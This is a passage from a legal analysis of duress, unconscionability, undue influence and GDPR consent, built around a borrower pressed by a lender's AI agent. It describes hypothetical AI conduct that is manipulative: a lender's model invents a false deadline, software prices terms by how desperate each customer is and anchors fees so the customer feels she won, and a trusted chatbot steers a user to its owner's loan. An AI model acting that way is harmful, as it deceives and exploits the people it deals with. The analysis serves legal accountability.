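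PIAC probably fails the test. The trial judge found that the airline had designed its notice and new terms to make agents lose the claims they had built up. If it could not have made them give up those claims, it would presumably have kept selling tickets through them. The test doesn't fit the case exactly, because Elhauge's ranking deals with changes to an existing contract and PIAC had lawfully ended the old one. Still, a court could apply the test without deciding what PIAC believed.

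Elhauge's test works less well for institutions that habitually behave badly, because it rejects Nozick's moral baseline and looks only at what would have happened otherwise. If a lender routinely sends accounts to collections before its contracts allow, its message to Mara counts as an uncontrived warning. Elhauge could correctly reply that Mara is better off with the plan than without it. But a court that considered only that comparison would let the lender charge her $180 to refrain from breaking its own contract.

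### Losing the right to enforce

Kiener and Patterson look for the fault in the conduct of the person who wants to enforce the contract. They argue that enforcing a contract means telling another person "you owe this to me", which requires the standing to make that demand. Drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, they add that people have this standing only if they respected the other person's capacity to decide for herself when they obtained her agreement, so anyone who used improper pressure has lost that standing. Kiener and Patterson take this idea from Samuel Pufendorf, an early modern theorist of contract, who held that some wrongdoing makes a person unfit to acquire a right.

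They use two examples from Tom Dougherty to show that the victim's feelings cannot determine whether consent is valid. A customer wants to enter a nightclub's VIP area. In one version, he threatens to stop coming, which would cost the struggling club $1,000. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner feels equal pressure and gives in both times, but only the threat to lie invalidates his consent.

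Whether pressure is improper depends on the relationship between the parties. Companies may bargain hard with each other, but a business may not use high-pressure tactics on consumers or exploit their lack of expertise. Kiener and Patterson also expect victims to use any adequate legal means of protecting themselves, though they expect far less of a consumer than of a company with lawyers. Demanding an answer by tonight might therefore disqualify Mara's lender, even if one company could properly demand the same of another.

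Kiener and Patterson test the "no reasonable alternative" requirement with a hypothetical emergency. A manufacturer urgently needs a machine part to fulfil a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the usual price. Paying would hurt the manufacturer about as much as missing the deadline, so refusing is a reasonable alternative. Kiener and Patterson think the supplier still coerces the manufacturer. They borrow Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure, which is the cost of refusing minus the cost of complying, and coercive burden, which is the sum of the two costs. If Mara must choose between a $180 plan and a $300 loss, the pressure is $120 and the burden is $480. If the lender raised its fee to $290, she would plainly be worse off, but the pressure would fall to $10 while the burden would rise to $590.

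The arithmetic shows a real weakness in the legal test, but the example is less convincing. The supplier did not break the machine, and Kiener and Patterson hold that desperate circumstances alone do not amount to duress. Lord Hodge would probably let the supplier charge what it liked. To condemn the supplier, Kiener and Patterson need a rule for when charging a desperate customer more becomes wrongful, and appealing to the norms of commercial dealing does not supply one.

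Their account is clearer about a party that withholds money it owes to extract a concession. They treat this as disqualifying, even between companies. Much of what PIAC did fits that description, but they do not explain whether an honest mistake about the debt would excuse it.

### Five things Mara's agent might say

The table applies the American requirement of improper pressure and the English requirement of illegitimate pressure to five messages. The results are predictions, and the English ones are less certain because Mara is a consumer.

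| What the agent says | The facts | American law | English law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We send every account to collections at two weeks, and yours reaches that point tonight." | This is true, and the contract allows it | Proper | Legitimate |
| "Take the plan, or your account goes to collections tonight." | The contract allows it, but the lender usually waits a month and moved the date to hurry her | Probably improper | Legitimate between businesses, unclear for a consumer |
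| "Take the plan, or we will not give you the month your contract promises." | The lender means it | Improper if it breaches the duty of good faith | Illegitimate |
| "Take the plan, or we will tell the police you lied about your income." | She did lie on her application | Improper | Illegitimate |
| "You have until tonight, and then your account goes to collections." | Nobody has set a date | Probably improper, and a misrepresentation | Misrepresentation is the better claim |

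Even the true statement of policy needs checking against the plan's other terms. Elhauge observes that a threat can be contrived because it demands more than the person making it would have settled for.

The message about the moved date is the hardest to judge. An American court could find that the lender breached its duty of good faith under the loan contract. Or, if the plan's terms were unfair, it could find that the lender gained little except Mara's signature by acting two weeks early. An English judge might compare the new date with PIAC's ticket cut, which was lawful and intended to weaken the other side.

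Proving that Mara lied or owes the money would not excuse the lender's threat to go to the police. Kiener and Patterson cite a 1954 American decision holding that an agreement obtained by threatening prosecution is void even if the debt is real.

A bluff can frighten people as effectively as a real threat, but Mara would do better to sue for misrepresentation over the invented deadline, since Moffatt won against Air Canada by showing carelessness, without having to prove any threat. Lord Hodge also noted that someone who gives in to a fraudulent statement may have a claim for deceit.

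Mara would still have to meet the other requirements of duress. She can show that the moved date and the invented deadline caused her to agree, because with five more days she would have used the credit union. She is less certain to show that she had no reasonable alternative. A court might decide that she could have accepted a $300 loss and sued for it later, though few people would go to court over that amount.

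### When nobody chose the sentence

Lord Burrows's test depends on what the threatening party believed, which makes it hard to apply when a model wrote the threat. Suppose the lender told its model to get as many late borrowers as possible onto repayment plans. The model wrote "tonight" because messages with deadlines had worked before. No employee chose the word, and the managers can truthfully say they never meant to give anyone a false date. If that were a complete defence, lenders would have a good reason not to read their models' messages.

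A court could look elsewhere for evidence of what the lender knew. The account system showed that nobody had scheduled Mara's debt for collections. People chose to reward the model for acceptances and decided whether to check its messages for false deadlines. Managers may also have read complaints and left the agent running. A company can know things only through its staff and records, so a court could reasonably treat all of this as the lender's knowledge.

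Mara would have to prove bad faith, and most of the evidence is in the lender's logs. Lord Burrows offered claimants some help by saying that the more unreasonable a belief is, the more evidence a court will want before it accepts that the defendant held it. If the belief is manifestly unreasonable, the defendant may have to produce that evidence.

Bad faith that begins after the agreement may not establish duress. By the time of the appeal in the cigarette case, Gallaher knew that CTN had never owed the £17,000 but kept the money. The court still found no duress, though one judge wondered whether CTN could claim the money back as unjust enrichment. A lender that learned about the false deadline from Mara's complaint and still insisted on its $180 would be in much the same position.

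Elhauge's test suits AI agents better because it depends on what the institution would otherwise have done, not on anyone's purpose. A lender could partly measure this by sending no messages to a random sample of late borrowers and counting how many of their accounts went to collections that night. If only 5% did, a message telling every late borrower that their account would go to collections that night would be false for most of them. The experiment would not expose a policy that existed only to make the messages credible, so an assessor should also find out when and why the lender adopted the policy.

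### Unequal power without a wrongful threat

A serious objection to duress law is that courts applying it take existing power for granted. PIAC could lawfully cut the agency's tickets because the agency, already the weaker party, had accepted a one-sided standard contract that allowed the cut. If Mara's loan agreement lets the lender use collectors whenever it likes, she will find it harder to show that the threat was improper. An institution strong enough to give itself wide powers in a contract can then threaten to use them. Lord Hodge quoted a legal scholar's admission that this approach leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked", and agreed that judges should generally leave the problem to legislators.

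Kiener and Patterson answer with an argument from Wertheimer. People in desperate circumstances, like the surgeon's patient, need to be able to give valid consent. Someone close to starvation may want to accept an unattractive job. If every borrower without good options could cancel her repayment plan later, lenders might stop offering plans or charge more for them, and the debts of people like Mara would go straight to collections.

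Only the victim can cancel a contract made under duress, so a wider right to cancel would not hurt Mara once she had signed. It would hurt her earlier, by making lenders less willing to deal with her. That is a good reason to enforce bargains that help people out of trouble they were already in, but not bargains where the stronger party caused the trouble or made it worse to get a signature. Courts could refuse to enforce those bargains and still leave poor borrowers free to make contracts.

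### Cancelling the agreement in time

Duress makes a contract voidable, which means it stands until the victim cancels it. Cancellation, or rescission, puts the parties back where they started as far as possible. Mara would still owe the $900, but she would recover whatever she had paid of the $180 fee. The arbitration clause and the lender's access to her bank records would end, although the lender would still know what it had already read.

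The victim can also affirm the contract, or keep it in force, and may do so without meaning to. In a Canadian case, an investment firm's manager confronted an employee without notice and made him sign a promise to pay a client's debt. The court would have found duress, but the employee's later conduct had affirmed the agreement.

Judges in New Zealand have recently disagreed about how much delay matters in a duress claim. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Case Synopsis* (2026), the High Court found in October 2024 that Jinxing Liu and his son had used blackmail to obtain a deed. Grant and Archibald (2026), writing for Liu in *Submissions for the Appellant*, say that Hua Wu handed over $600,000 and a property in November 2018 and did not sue until March 2022. The High Court judge held that Wu could once have cancelled the deed but had affirmed it by waiting more than three years.

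In October 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled for Wu. It held that the deed was illegal and therefore void from the beginning, so delay could not make it valid. It added that it would have disagreed with the judge about affirmation. The Supreme Court heard Liu's appeal on 6 August 2026. Liu's lawyers rely on the delay and on Wu's friendly attempts to meet their client in 2019. Wu's lawyers reply in *Respondents submissions* (2026) that he did not affirm the deed by staying silent, and that Liu is trying to keep the proceeds of blackmail. If the Supreme Court upholds the Court of Appeal's approach, Mara could wait a long time and still challenge a plan obtained by threatening her with the police.

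For the other kinds of threat, she should object as soon as the pressure ends. Every instalment she then pays without protest could look like acceptance. She may be able to argue that the pressure continues as long as the lender can send her to collections over a missed payment, but it would be safer to complain in writing as soon as she learns that the deadline was false.

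## Testing the bargain: unconscionability

Mara may be able to avoid parts of the plan even if the lender never made the kind of improper threat that duress depends on. A court can refuse to enforce a bargain as unconscionable, usually only if unequal bargaining left one side unable to properly protect its own interests and the resulting terms were unfair to that side.

A rescue at sea shows how unconscionability differs from duress. In the early 1900s, the *Port Caledonia* came loose in a storm in Holyhead harbour, in Wales, and drifted towards another ship. When the *Port Caledonia*'s master called for a tug, he was told "£1,000 or no rope", according to *Uber v. Heller and Unconscionability* (2020). He protested but agreed, and the court later objected to the price and cut it by 80%. Duress would have been hard to prove, because the tug's crew had not caused the storm and threatened only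 to leave the ship as they found it.

### The furniture store's instalment plan

The best-known American case concerns Ora Lee Williams, who was raising seven children in Washington, D.C., on $218 a month from the government. Between 1957 and 1962 she bought household goods on instalments from the Walker-Thomas furniture store. The store's printed contract let it take back goods if she missed a payment, and an obscure clause spread each payment across all the items she still owed money on.

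Suppose a customer owes $20 on a bed and then buys a $300 stereo. If her next payment of $32 went to the oldest debt first, she would own the bed. Under the store's clause, $2 goes to the bed and $30 to the stereo, so she still owes $18 on the bed. She owns neither until she has paid for both, and if she keeps buying, the store can eventually repossess everything.

Williams owed $164 when she bought a stereo for $514.95 in April 1962. The back of the contract listed her income and the name of her social worker, so the store knew what she could afford. She soon fell behind on her payments, and *The Other Walker Thomas* (Farr, 2023) reports that a US marshal seized everything she had bought from the store.

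A local appeals court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help Williams. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that unconscionability generally includes "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party and terms unreasonably favourable to the other. To decide whether a customer had a meaningful choice, a court should consider the parties' bargaining power, the customer's education and whether the seller hid important terms in fine print. The court sent the case back for the trial court to apply this test, without ruling that the contracts were unconscionable. Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought Williams understood her position. He also warned that poor customers need credit and that stores must be able to charge for the risk of giving it to them.

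American courts now usually call the two parts of the test procedural unconscionability, which concerns how the parties reached the agreement (for example, through surprise or pressure), and substantive unconscionability, which concerns the terms themselves. Many courts use a sliding scale, so that very harsh terms need less proof of unfair bargaining, and very unfair bargaining needs less proof that the terms are harsh.

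Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, also lets courts refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts. According to the official comments printed with Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Unconscionable contract or clause* (1965), its purpose is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to reallocate risks because one side had more bargaining power. Courts judge the terms by the circumstances when the parties made the contract. A Hawaii court has held that the section covers only sales of goods, so Mara would have to rely on the judge-made rule for her loan, as Williams did for her furniture.

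### David Heller and the $14,500 fee

David Heller delivered food in Toronto through Uber's app. He earned 400 to 600 Canadian dollars for a week of 40 to 50 hours. To get the work he had to click "I agree" twice on a fourteen-page contract that he could not negotiate. In 2017 he started a class action for 400 million Canadian dollars, arguing that Uber's drivers were employees and that the company had denied them their rights under Ontario law.

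Uber asked the court to halt the case because the contract required all disputes to go through mediation and then arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. The contract named Amsterdam as the place of arbitration and applied Dutch law. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), starting this process cost US$14,500, close to Heller's annual income, before legal fees or travel. The contract did not mention the fee, and Uber had not attached the rules that set it.

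Courts normally let the arbitrator decide whether an arbitration clause is valid. Here, Heller would have had to pay US$14,500 to bring that challenge, and the fee was part of what he was challenging. Seven of the nine judges held that a court should decide whether the clause is valid when there is a real prospect that the question would otherwise never be decided.

Justices Rosalie Abella and Malcolm Rowe, writing for those seven, required unequal bargaining power and a resulting "improvident" bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker. Bargaining power is unequal in this sense when one party cannot adequately protect its interests. It may depend so heavily on the other party that it would accept almost anything, or the other party may be the only one that can really understand the terms.

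How a court judges the terms depends on why the parties were unequal. If the weaker party was desperate, almost any deal would improve her position, so the court should ask whether the stronger party gained too much, for instance by charging far more than the market price. This is roughly the rule that Kiener and Patterson needed to condemn the supplier who charged five times the usual price for an urgently needed machine part. If the weaker party did not understand the terms, the court should ask whether the terms defeated her reasonable expectations.

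Uber wanted a stricter test that required gross unfairness, an overwhelming imbalance of power, a lack of independent advice and proof that the stronger party knowingly took advantage. The majority rejected it because accidental exploitation hurts the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation does. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for people dealing with AI agents. Mara would not have to prove what anyone at the lender believed or intended when its model wrote to her.

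Heller could not negotiate and had no reason to suspect that a reference to the Chamber's rules meant he would have to pay such a large fee. The fee was also out of proportion to any award he could have expected when he signed. The majority held the arbitration clause invalid, so Heller could continue his lawsuit in Ontario.

### The judges who disagreed

Justice Russell Brown agreed that the clause was invalid but would have relied on public policy, because a contract may not shut a person out of every independent means of settling a dispute. He thought Heller had in effect agreed "not to arbitrate". Brown thought unconscionability required a special vulnerability, such as cognitive impairment or being stranded at sea, and that the stronger party must at least have had reason to know of it. Almost every contract involves some inequality, so if a standard form were enough, judges could review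 the fairness of nearly everything consumers sign.

Brown also pointed out that the majority's reasoning seemed to let Uber save the clause from being unconscionable by stating the fee in the contract. This is a good objection, because a driver who needs the work would probably sign anyway and still be unable to pay US$14,500 later. But Brown's alternative covers only clauses that block access to justice, so it would not help a borrower whose lender charged an outrageous price but left her free to sue.

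Justice Suzanne Côté would have sent the case to arbitration on condition that Uber advance the fees. She noted that Heller had as long as he liked to read the contract and chose not to. He had made more than 300 complaints through Uber's free internal process, and Uber had resolved most of them within 48 hours. She argued that everyone knows settling disputes costs money, and that treating adults as unable to grasp this "infantilizes" them. She added that Amsterdam was only the legal seat of the arbitration and that Uber had agreed to hold the hearing in Ontario.

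Her solution would have removed Heller's immediate obstacle but done little for drivers who read the clause, learned the price and gave up before reaching a judge. A company could keep such a clause to discourage claims and offer to pay only when somebody challenged it.

### Undue influence and trusted chatbots

Undue influence is a separate ground for undoing an agreement, based on trust or domination. Section 177 of the American Restatement covers unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that he will not act against her welfare. English courts presume undue influence if one party trusted the other and the deal is hard to explain on ordinary grounds. The trusted party must then show that the other made up her own mind, often by proving she had independent advice.

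Institutions, like relatives and carers, can exert undue influence. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1974), an elderly English farmer mortgaged his home to guarantee the debts of his son's company. He had long relied on the bank for advice, and the bank let him sign without suggesting that he consult anyone else. The Court of Appeal set the guarantee aside.

A company whose chatbot people confide in could end up in the bank's position. Suppose Mara had spent a year telling the assistant in a budgeting app about her rent, debts and divorce, and had usually followed its advice. The app's owner also lends money, and the assistant recommends the owner's $180 plan without mentioning the credit union. Mara could argue that the company invited her trust and then used it to sell her a loan. It should not matter that the assistant has no motive of its own, because the company profits from the advice.

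A court would have to extend the doctrine, since judges developed it for relationships between people. The company would also point to any notice that the assistant does not give financial advice, but that notice should count for little if the assistant then advised Mara every week. If the app and the lender are separate companies, Mara's case against the lender is weaker, because the Restatement protects a lender that acted in good faith and had no reason to know of the influence. A lender that pays the app a commission for each borrower would find it harder to use that defence.

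Mara had no history with the lender's own agent and knew whom it worked for, so she would do better to rely on unconscionability against the lender.

### Mara's fee and arbitration clause

Mara can probably show procedural unfairness. She had one evening to decide, she could not negotiate, and only the lender knew what would happen if she refused. The fee is harder to attack. If she repays in six equal monthly instalments, $180 on a $900 debt amounts to interest of about 66% a year, but the credit union's $120 would come to about 44% on the same schedule. The lender is charging one and a half times the market price, whereas the *Port Caledonia*'s tug charged five times what the court thought fair.

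Raising the fee to $290 weakens one part of Mara's claim of duress but strengthens her claim of unconscionability, because she would pay more than twice the market price, at a rate of over 100% a year.

Whether the arbitration clause is fair depends mostly on how much arbitration costs. If Mara has a 70% chance of recovering her $180 fee, her claim is worth $126 on average. If arbitration would cost her more than $126 that she cannot get back, the claim is not worth bringing, even though she would probably win.

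Canadian cases since *Heller* show which details matter. Torys' *ONCA declines to enforce arbitration agreement* (2024) explains that the cryptocurrency platform Binance told new users they could sign up in under 30 seconds, and changed its arbitration clause four times without their agreement. The final version required arbitration in Hong Kong, however small the dispute, and Ontario's Court of Appeal refused to enforce it in 2024. Amazon did better with a clause that set a $200 filing fee, which it would refund for claims under $10,000. James Plotkin, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that customers could also arbitrate by phone or in writing, or go to a small claims court instead.

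The table applies these comparisons to four possible terms. The results are predictions, and a statute that caps interest or bans a clause would override them.

| Term | Comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $180 fee | $60 more than the credit union | The court enforces it |
| $290 fee | $170 more than the credit union | The court may reduce it |
| Arbitration in a distant city, with a $500 fee that Mara cannot recover | Costs more than any claim she is likely to have | The court strikes it out |
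| Arbitration by phone at the lender's expense, with small claims court as an alternative | Similar to Amazon's clause | The court enforces it |

Mara would face an extra difficulty in the United States. The Federal Arbitration Act allows courts to reject an arbitration clause on grounds that apply to any contract, including unconscionability, but not simply because it requires arbitration. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act overrode a California rule against class-action bans in many consumer contracts. Someone with a $180 claim may therefore have to pursue it alone.

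### When an AI writes terms for one person

Williams and Heller each signed a form that many others had also signed, but an AI agent can write or price terms for each customer separately. Lombardi (2026), in *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts*, describes online shops and insurers that tailor contracts to customers' behaviour and predicted risk, and agents that adjust interest rates without a person approving each change. He doubts that people give informed consent when they do not know that an algorithm chose their terms, or on what basis.

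Tailored terms weaken the usual defence of standard forms, which is that a few careful customers read the terms and avoid bad ones, so sellers improve the form for everybody to keep those customers. Careful readers were already scarce. *Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) cites a study in which consumers opened software licence agreements 0.08% of the time. If a seller's software can recognise the careful customers, the seller can offer them good terms and everyone else worse ones. A journalist or regulator who asks for a copy of the contract may see only the version written for her.

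Tailoring also lets an institution charge people more when their alternatives are worse. Suppose that three late borrowers would lose $120, $200 and $300 if they refused a repayment plan, and that the plans cost the lender nothing to provide. If the lender must charge everyone the same fee, it earns the most by charging just under $200, which two borrowers accept, for a total of nearly $400. If it can predict how much each borrower will tolerate, it can charge them just under $120, $200 and $300, and collect nearly $620.

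The borrower with the best fallback now gets a plan, though she gains almost nothing from it. The borrower with the worst fallback pays about $100 more because she is desperate. All three are still slightly better off accepting than refusing, so a court that compared each plan only with refusal would find nothing wrong. It needs to compare the fee with the market price, as *Heller* suggests, or with what the lender charged similar borrowers.

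The lender's records could allow that second comparison. A higher fee for a borrower who is more likely to default covers a real risk. But if two borrowers owe the same amount and are equally likely to repay, and the one with no savings pays $100 more, the lender is charging for her desperation. The same records may satisfy judges like Brown, who want proof that the stronger party had reason to know of the weakness. A lender whose software scores borrowers by how urgently they need money is in much the same position as Walker-Thomas, whose contract with Williams named her social worker.

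Tailored terms are sometimes fairer, as a company might argue, because they are no longer "take it or leave it". Walmart's chatbot, for example, let suppliers trade a discount for longer notice. But an agent that has already predicted the most Mara will pay can start with a fee of $350, let her bargain it down to $290 and leave her feeling that she won. An assessor should check whether anything she said could have brought the fee below what the software predicted she would accept.

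The argument matters legally in Europe because the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair consumer terms applies only to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. A company could claim that a clause its agent composed during a conversation falls outside the directive. Consumers could reply, with good reason, that they had no real chance to influence a term that software fitted to their data. The directive also generally exempts the price itself if it is plainly stated, so it might not help with a tailored fee.

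### Unpredictable results

Girgis argues in *The Expansion of Unconscionability* that the Canadian test is too broad to guide anyone. Most standard forms are hard to read and favour the company that drafted them, so most could meet both parts of the test. The majority insisted that a standard form alone does not prove unequal bargaining power, but in her view it never explained what more a court needs. She would leave the problem to legislators, who can weigh the competing interests and give companies clear rules in advance. She also doubts that Heller's bargain was clearly improvident, given how many complaints Uber had resolved for him without charge.

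American law is not much more certain. Harvard Law Review's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* observes that states differ widely and that few American courts would find procedural unfairness merely because a contract is standard-form. Some courts consider how long the customer had to read it, and others whether the seller had a monopoly. Even the federal trial court in Washington, applying Judge Wright's test, has required "something more", such as great necessity and a complete lack of negotiation.

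The majority replied that freedom of contract remains the general rule, and that companies can protect themselves by making terms clearer or less one-sided. Madden, in *A New Gig for Unconscionability*, welcomes the decision because it protects gig workers from oppressive terms. Later cases offer some support for the majority's reply, since they give companies a fairly good idea of how to write an enforceable clause. According to Mondaq's *Ontario Court of Appeal declines to enforce arbitration agreement as unconscionable*, the arbitration clauses that survive tend to provide for local law, nearby or online hearings, affordable fees or a chance to opt out.

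Rulings on price are still much harder to predict. Nobody can say whether a fee becomes unconscionable at twice the market price or at four times, and a lender that sets a different fee for every borrower will run into this uncertainty constantly. Girgis is right that a legal cap would be clearer. But legislators cannot foresee every term that software might write, and courts can deal with the ones they miss.

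### What a court can do about an unfair term

Under section 2-302, a court that finds a term unconscionable can refuse to enforce the contract, enforce the rest without the unfair term, or limit the term so that its result is no longer unfair. The official comments recommend the first option only if the contract is unfair throughout.

This flexibility could suit Mara better than a claim of duress. If she cancelled the whole plan for duress, she would escape the fee but lose her six months to pay, and she might face collections again. Under unconscionability, a court could strike out the arbitration clause or lower the fee and keep the repayment schedule.

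Unconscionability's main weakness is that American courts generally treat it as a defence and do not award damages for it, as the *Sales and Leases Outline* explains. It protects Mara best if she stops paying the fee and the lender sues her. If she has already paid, she may need another legal ground to get the money back.

A company also risks little by keeping a clause that no court would enforce. If it uses the clause against 1,000 customers and five challenge it successfully, it still benefits from the clause in the other 995 cases.

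### Cherry's proposal

Cherry wants to make companies pay for using such terms. Her main example is a lawsuit against Disney. In October 2023, a doctor with severe allergies died after eating at a restaurant in Disney Springs, Florida. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the restaurant and Disney, alleging that the staff had repeatedly assured the couple the food was safe. Disney asked the court to send the case to arbitration because Piccolo had accepted the terms of a free trial of its streaming service, Disney+, years earlier. Disney withdrew the request in August 2024 after a public outcry, but left the clause in its terms.

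Cherry proposes a defence and a new tort. The defence would extend the old doctrine of fraud in the inception, which protects people who were misled about what they were agreeing to. Someone who signed up to watch films could argue that she never agreed to give up a jury trial over a death in a restaurant. The tort, called abuse of contract, would be modelled on the existing tort of abuse of process. Customers could sue online retailers that insert overreaching terms to frighten people out of using their rights, and no contract could waive the claim.

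The tort would correct the incentive to keep unenforceable clauses, because a company could owe damages as well as lose the clause. It would also make the unpredictability that troubles Girgis more serious, since a company might owe damages for misjudging whether a clause was enforceable. Courts could limit that risk by reserving the tort for terms that no reasonable lawyer would expect a court to enforce, or that a company kept using after losing in court.

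Cherry's proposed tort targets terms that companies insert to frighten people, so a lender using AI-written terms could say that its model chose the clause, just as it might say of a false deadline. A court could again check the lender's own records for evidence such as borrowers dropping valid complaints. The tort may also matter more as companies tailor terms to individuals. Disney backed down because millions of people could see that they had accepted the same clause as Piccolo. If an AI agent had written the clause for him alone, other customers would have had no reason to think it affected them.

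## Judging consent given to employers, dominant platforms, public bodies and hospitals

When Mara typed yes, she also agreed to let the lender read her bank transactions. To escape the fee or the arbitration clause, she would have to prove wrongful pressure or an unfair bargain. Her permission to read the transactions, however, would fall under European data protection law, which treats a clear imbalance of power as a reason in itself to doubt consent and requires the institution to prove that the person was free to refuse. This rule applies to employers, dominant online platforms and public bodies. Hospitals have as much power over their patients, but medicine handles that power differently.

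### What "freely given" means in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, lets an organisation use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. These include the person's consent, the need to use the data to perform a contract with her, and a "legitimate interest" that outweighs her own interests. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear action.

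Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a contract or service depended on permission to use data that it did not need. Recital 43, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles, presumes that such consent is not free. Under the same recital, consent should not be a legal ground for using data where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly if one is a public authority.

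The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, divides "freely given" into imbalance, conditionality, granularity and detriment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) illustrate each of these with invented cases.

Public bodies can sometimes obtain valid consent despite the imbalance of power. A town can ask residents for their email addresses to send them news about roadworks, because anyone who declines can read the same news on the town's website. A photo-editing app that works only if its users share their location for advertising has a problem of conditionality, because it makes consent a condition of using the service. Granularity requires separate consent for each purpose, so a retailer cannot use one request to cover both its own marketing emails and passing customers' details to other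 companies in its group.

Detriment means being worse off after refusing or withdrawing consent. If an app disables some functions when a user stops sharing motion data it never needed, her consent was never valid and the company must delete the motion data it collected. But if a shopper stops sharing her preferences and a fashion retailer sends her general discounts instead of tailored ones, the EDPB sees no detriment, because she has lost only a permissible incentive.

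These two cases depend on a baseline, as Nozick's threats and offers did, and a company can often choose the baseline. If a service costs €10 a month and the company starts charging €12 to customers who refuse tracking, the extra €2 looks like a penalty. If the company first raises the price to €12 for everyone and then takes €2 off for customers who accept tracking, the difference looks like a discount, although customers end up paying the same prices either way. An assessor should therefore find out what the company charged before it began asking for the data.

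### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook's owner, now Meta, from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which considered whether people can freely consent to anything a dominant social network asks.

The Court ruled in July 2023 that a company's dominant position does not by itself prevent users from giving valid consent, according to the Court's own summary, which IEU Monitoring reprinted. But dominance is an important factor because it can limit users' freedom of choice and create a clear imbalance, and the company must prove that consent was free. The Court also held that users must be able to refuse data uses the contract does not require without giving up the whole service. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative,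 "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

Van de Waerdt (2023) thinks the Court's analysis of the GDPR mostly reaffirmed existing law. The Court sensibly treated dominance as relevant to whether consent is valid, but not as voiding it automatically. An automatic rule would prevent people from agreeing even to uses of their data that they wanted, while ignoring dominance would treat leaving a network that all your friends use like leaving any other website. However, the Court did not explain what fee would be appropriate, and Meta soon began charging one.

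### Consent or pay

In November 2023 Meta asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to either let it use their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The data protection authorities of the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg asked the European Data Protection Board whether a large platform could obtain valid consent this way.

*Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), concludes that in most cases large platforms cannot obtain valid consent to behavioural advertising if the only alternative they offer is paying a fee. People who refuse both options lose the service, and may lose contact with friends, news of their children's activities or a professional network. They cannot take their followers and old conversations with them, and they can hardly persuade everyone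 they know to move. The EDPB was especially wary of services that attract people by being free and start charging once people depend on them. It recommended a third option, free of charge, with advertising that uses little or no personal data, such as ads matched to the page. It did not make this compulsory, but thought it would make it much easier to prove that consent was freely given.

In its *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024), the advertising industry group Alliance Digitale objects that the Board imposed restrictions through non-binding guidance, in haste and without consulting those affected. It adds that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whose office had helped request the Board's opinion, publicly distanced himself from it. These are fair complaints about procedure, but they do not rebut the argument that people cannot easily leave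 a network their friends use.

The dispute then came under a second law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to obtain GDPR-standard consent before they combine certain personal data, and to offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The decision covered only March to November 2024, when users had just the two options. Meta then added a free version with less personalised ads.

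In January 2026, after further pressure, Meta began requiring users who do not subscribe to choose between personalised and less personalised ads. Meta (2026) says it has a "fundamental disagreement" with the Commission and that the Commission compelled it to change how it presents the choice.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) that the consent is still not free. It objects that Meta interrupts the less personalised version with ad breaks, describes it in discouraging terms, and shows it too late, after users have already chosen between ads and a subscription. BEUC has asked the Commission to consider periodic penalty payments.

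The objection to ad breaks is the strongest of these. Under the Digital Markets Act, the less personalised service may be worse only as a direct result of the platform not having the data, and BEUC points out that a lack of data does not require the platform to interrupt anyone. Meta could reply that it has to show less personalised ads more prominently because they earn less. But if lost income justified a worse service, a platform could make refusal unpleasant whenever data was profitable, and the equivalence requirement would protect very few people.

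### Employees and the data that trains AI

Employers face a stricter rule than platforms. If an employer asks to film a worker on the job, for example, the EDPB considers it unlikely that she could refuse without fearing the consequences. It concludes that employers should not rely on consent for most of the data they process about staff. A worker's dependence on her job is enough to undermine her consent, even if no manager threatens her.

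An exception applies if refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In the Board's example, a film crew will record in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background, and gives those who decline equivalent desks elsewhere in the building until filming ends.

In April 2026 Meta announced a much less voluntary arrangement for its own staff, in which a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would record their keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. Meta said AI agents need real examples of how people use computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the tool. By early June the company was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your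 concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

The recording covered employees in the United States, according to Netzwoche's *Meta stoppt internes Überwachungsprogramm* (2026), so the GDPR would not normally have protected them. The arrangement would still have failed the Board's test. An employee who has to ask her employer for an exemption is not free to refuse, and asking reveals her objection to the company. A half-hour pause might protect a call to her doctor, but not the rest of her working day. Most employees could also do their jobs without supplying training data, and Meta could have hired people who volunteered to record themselves.

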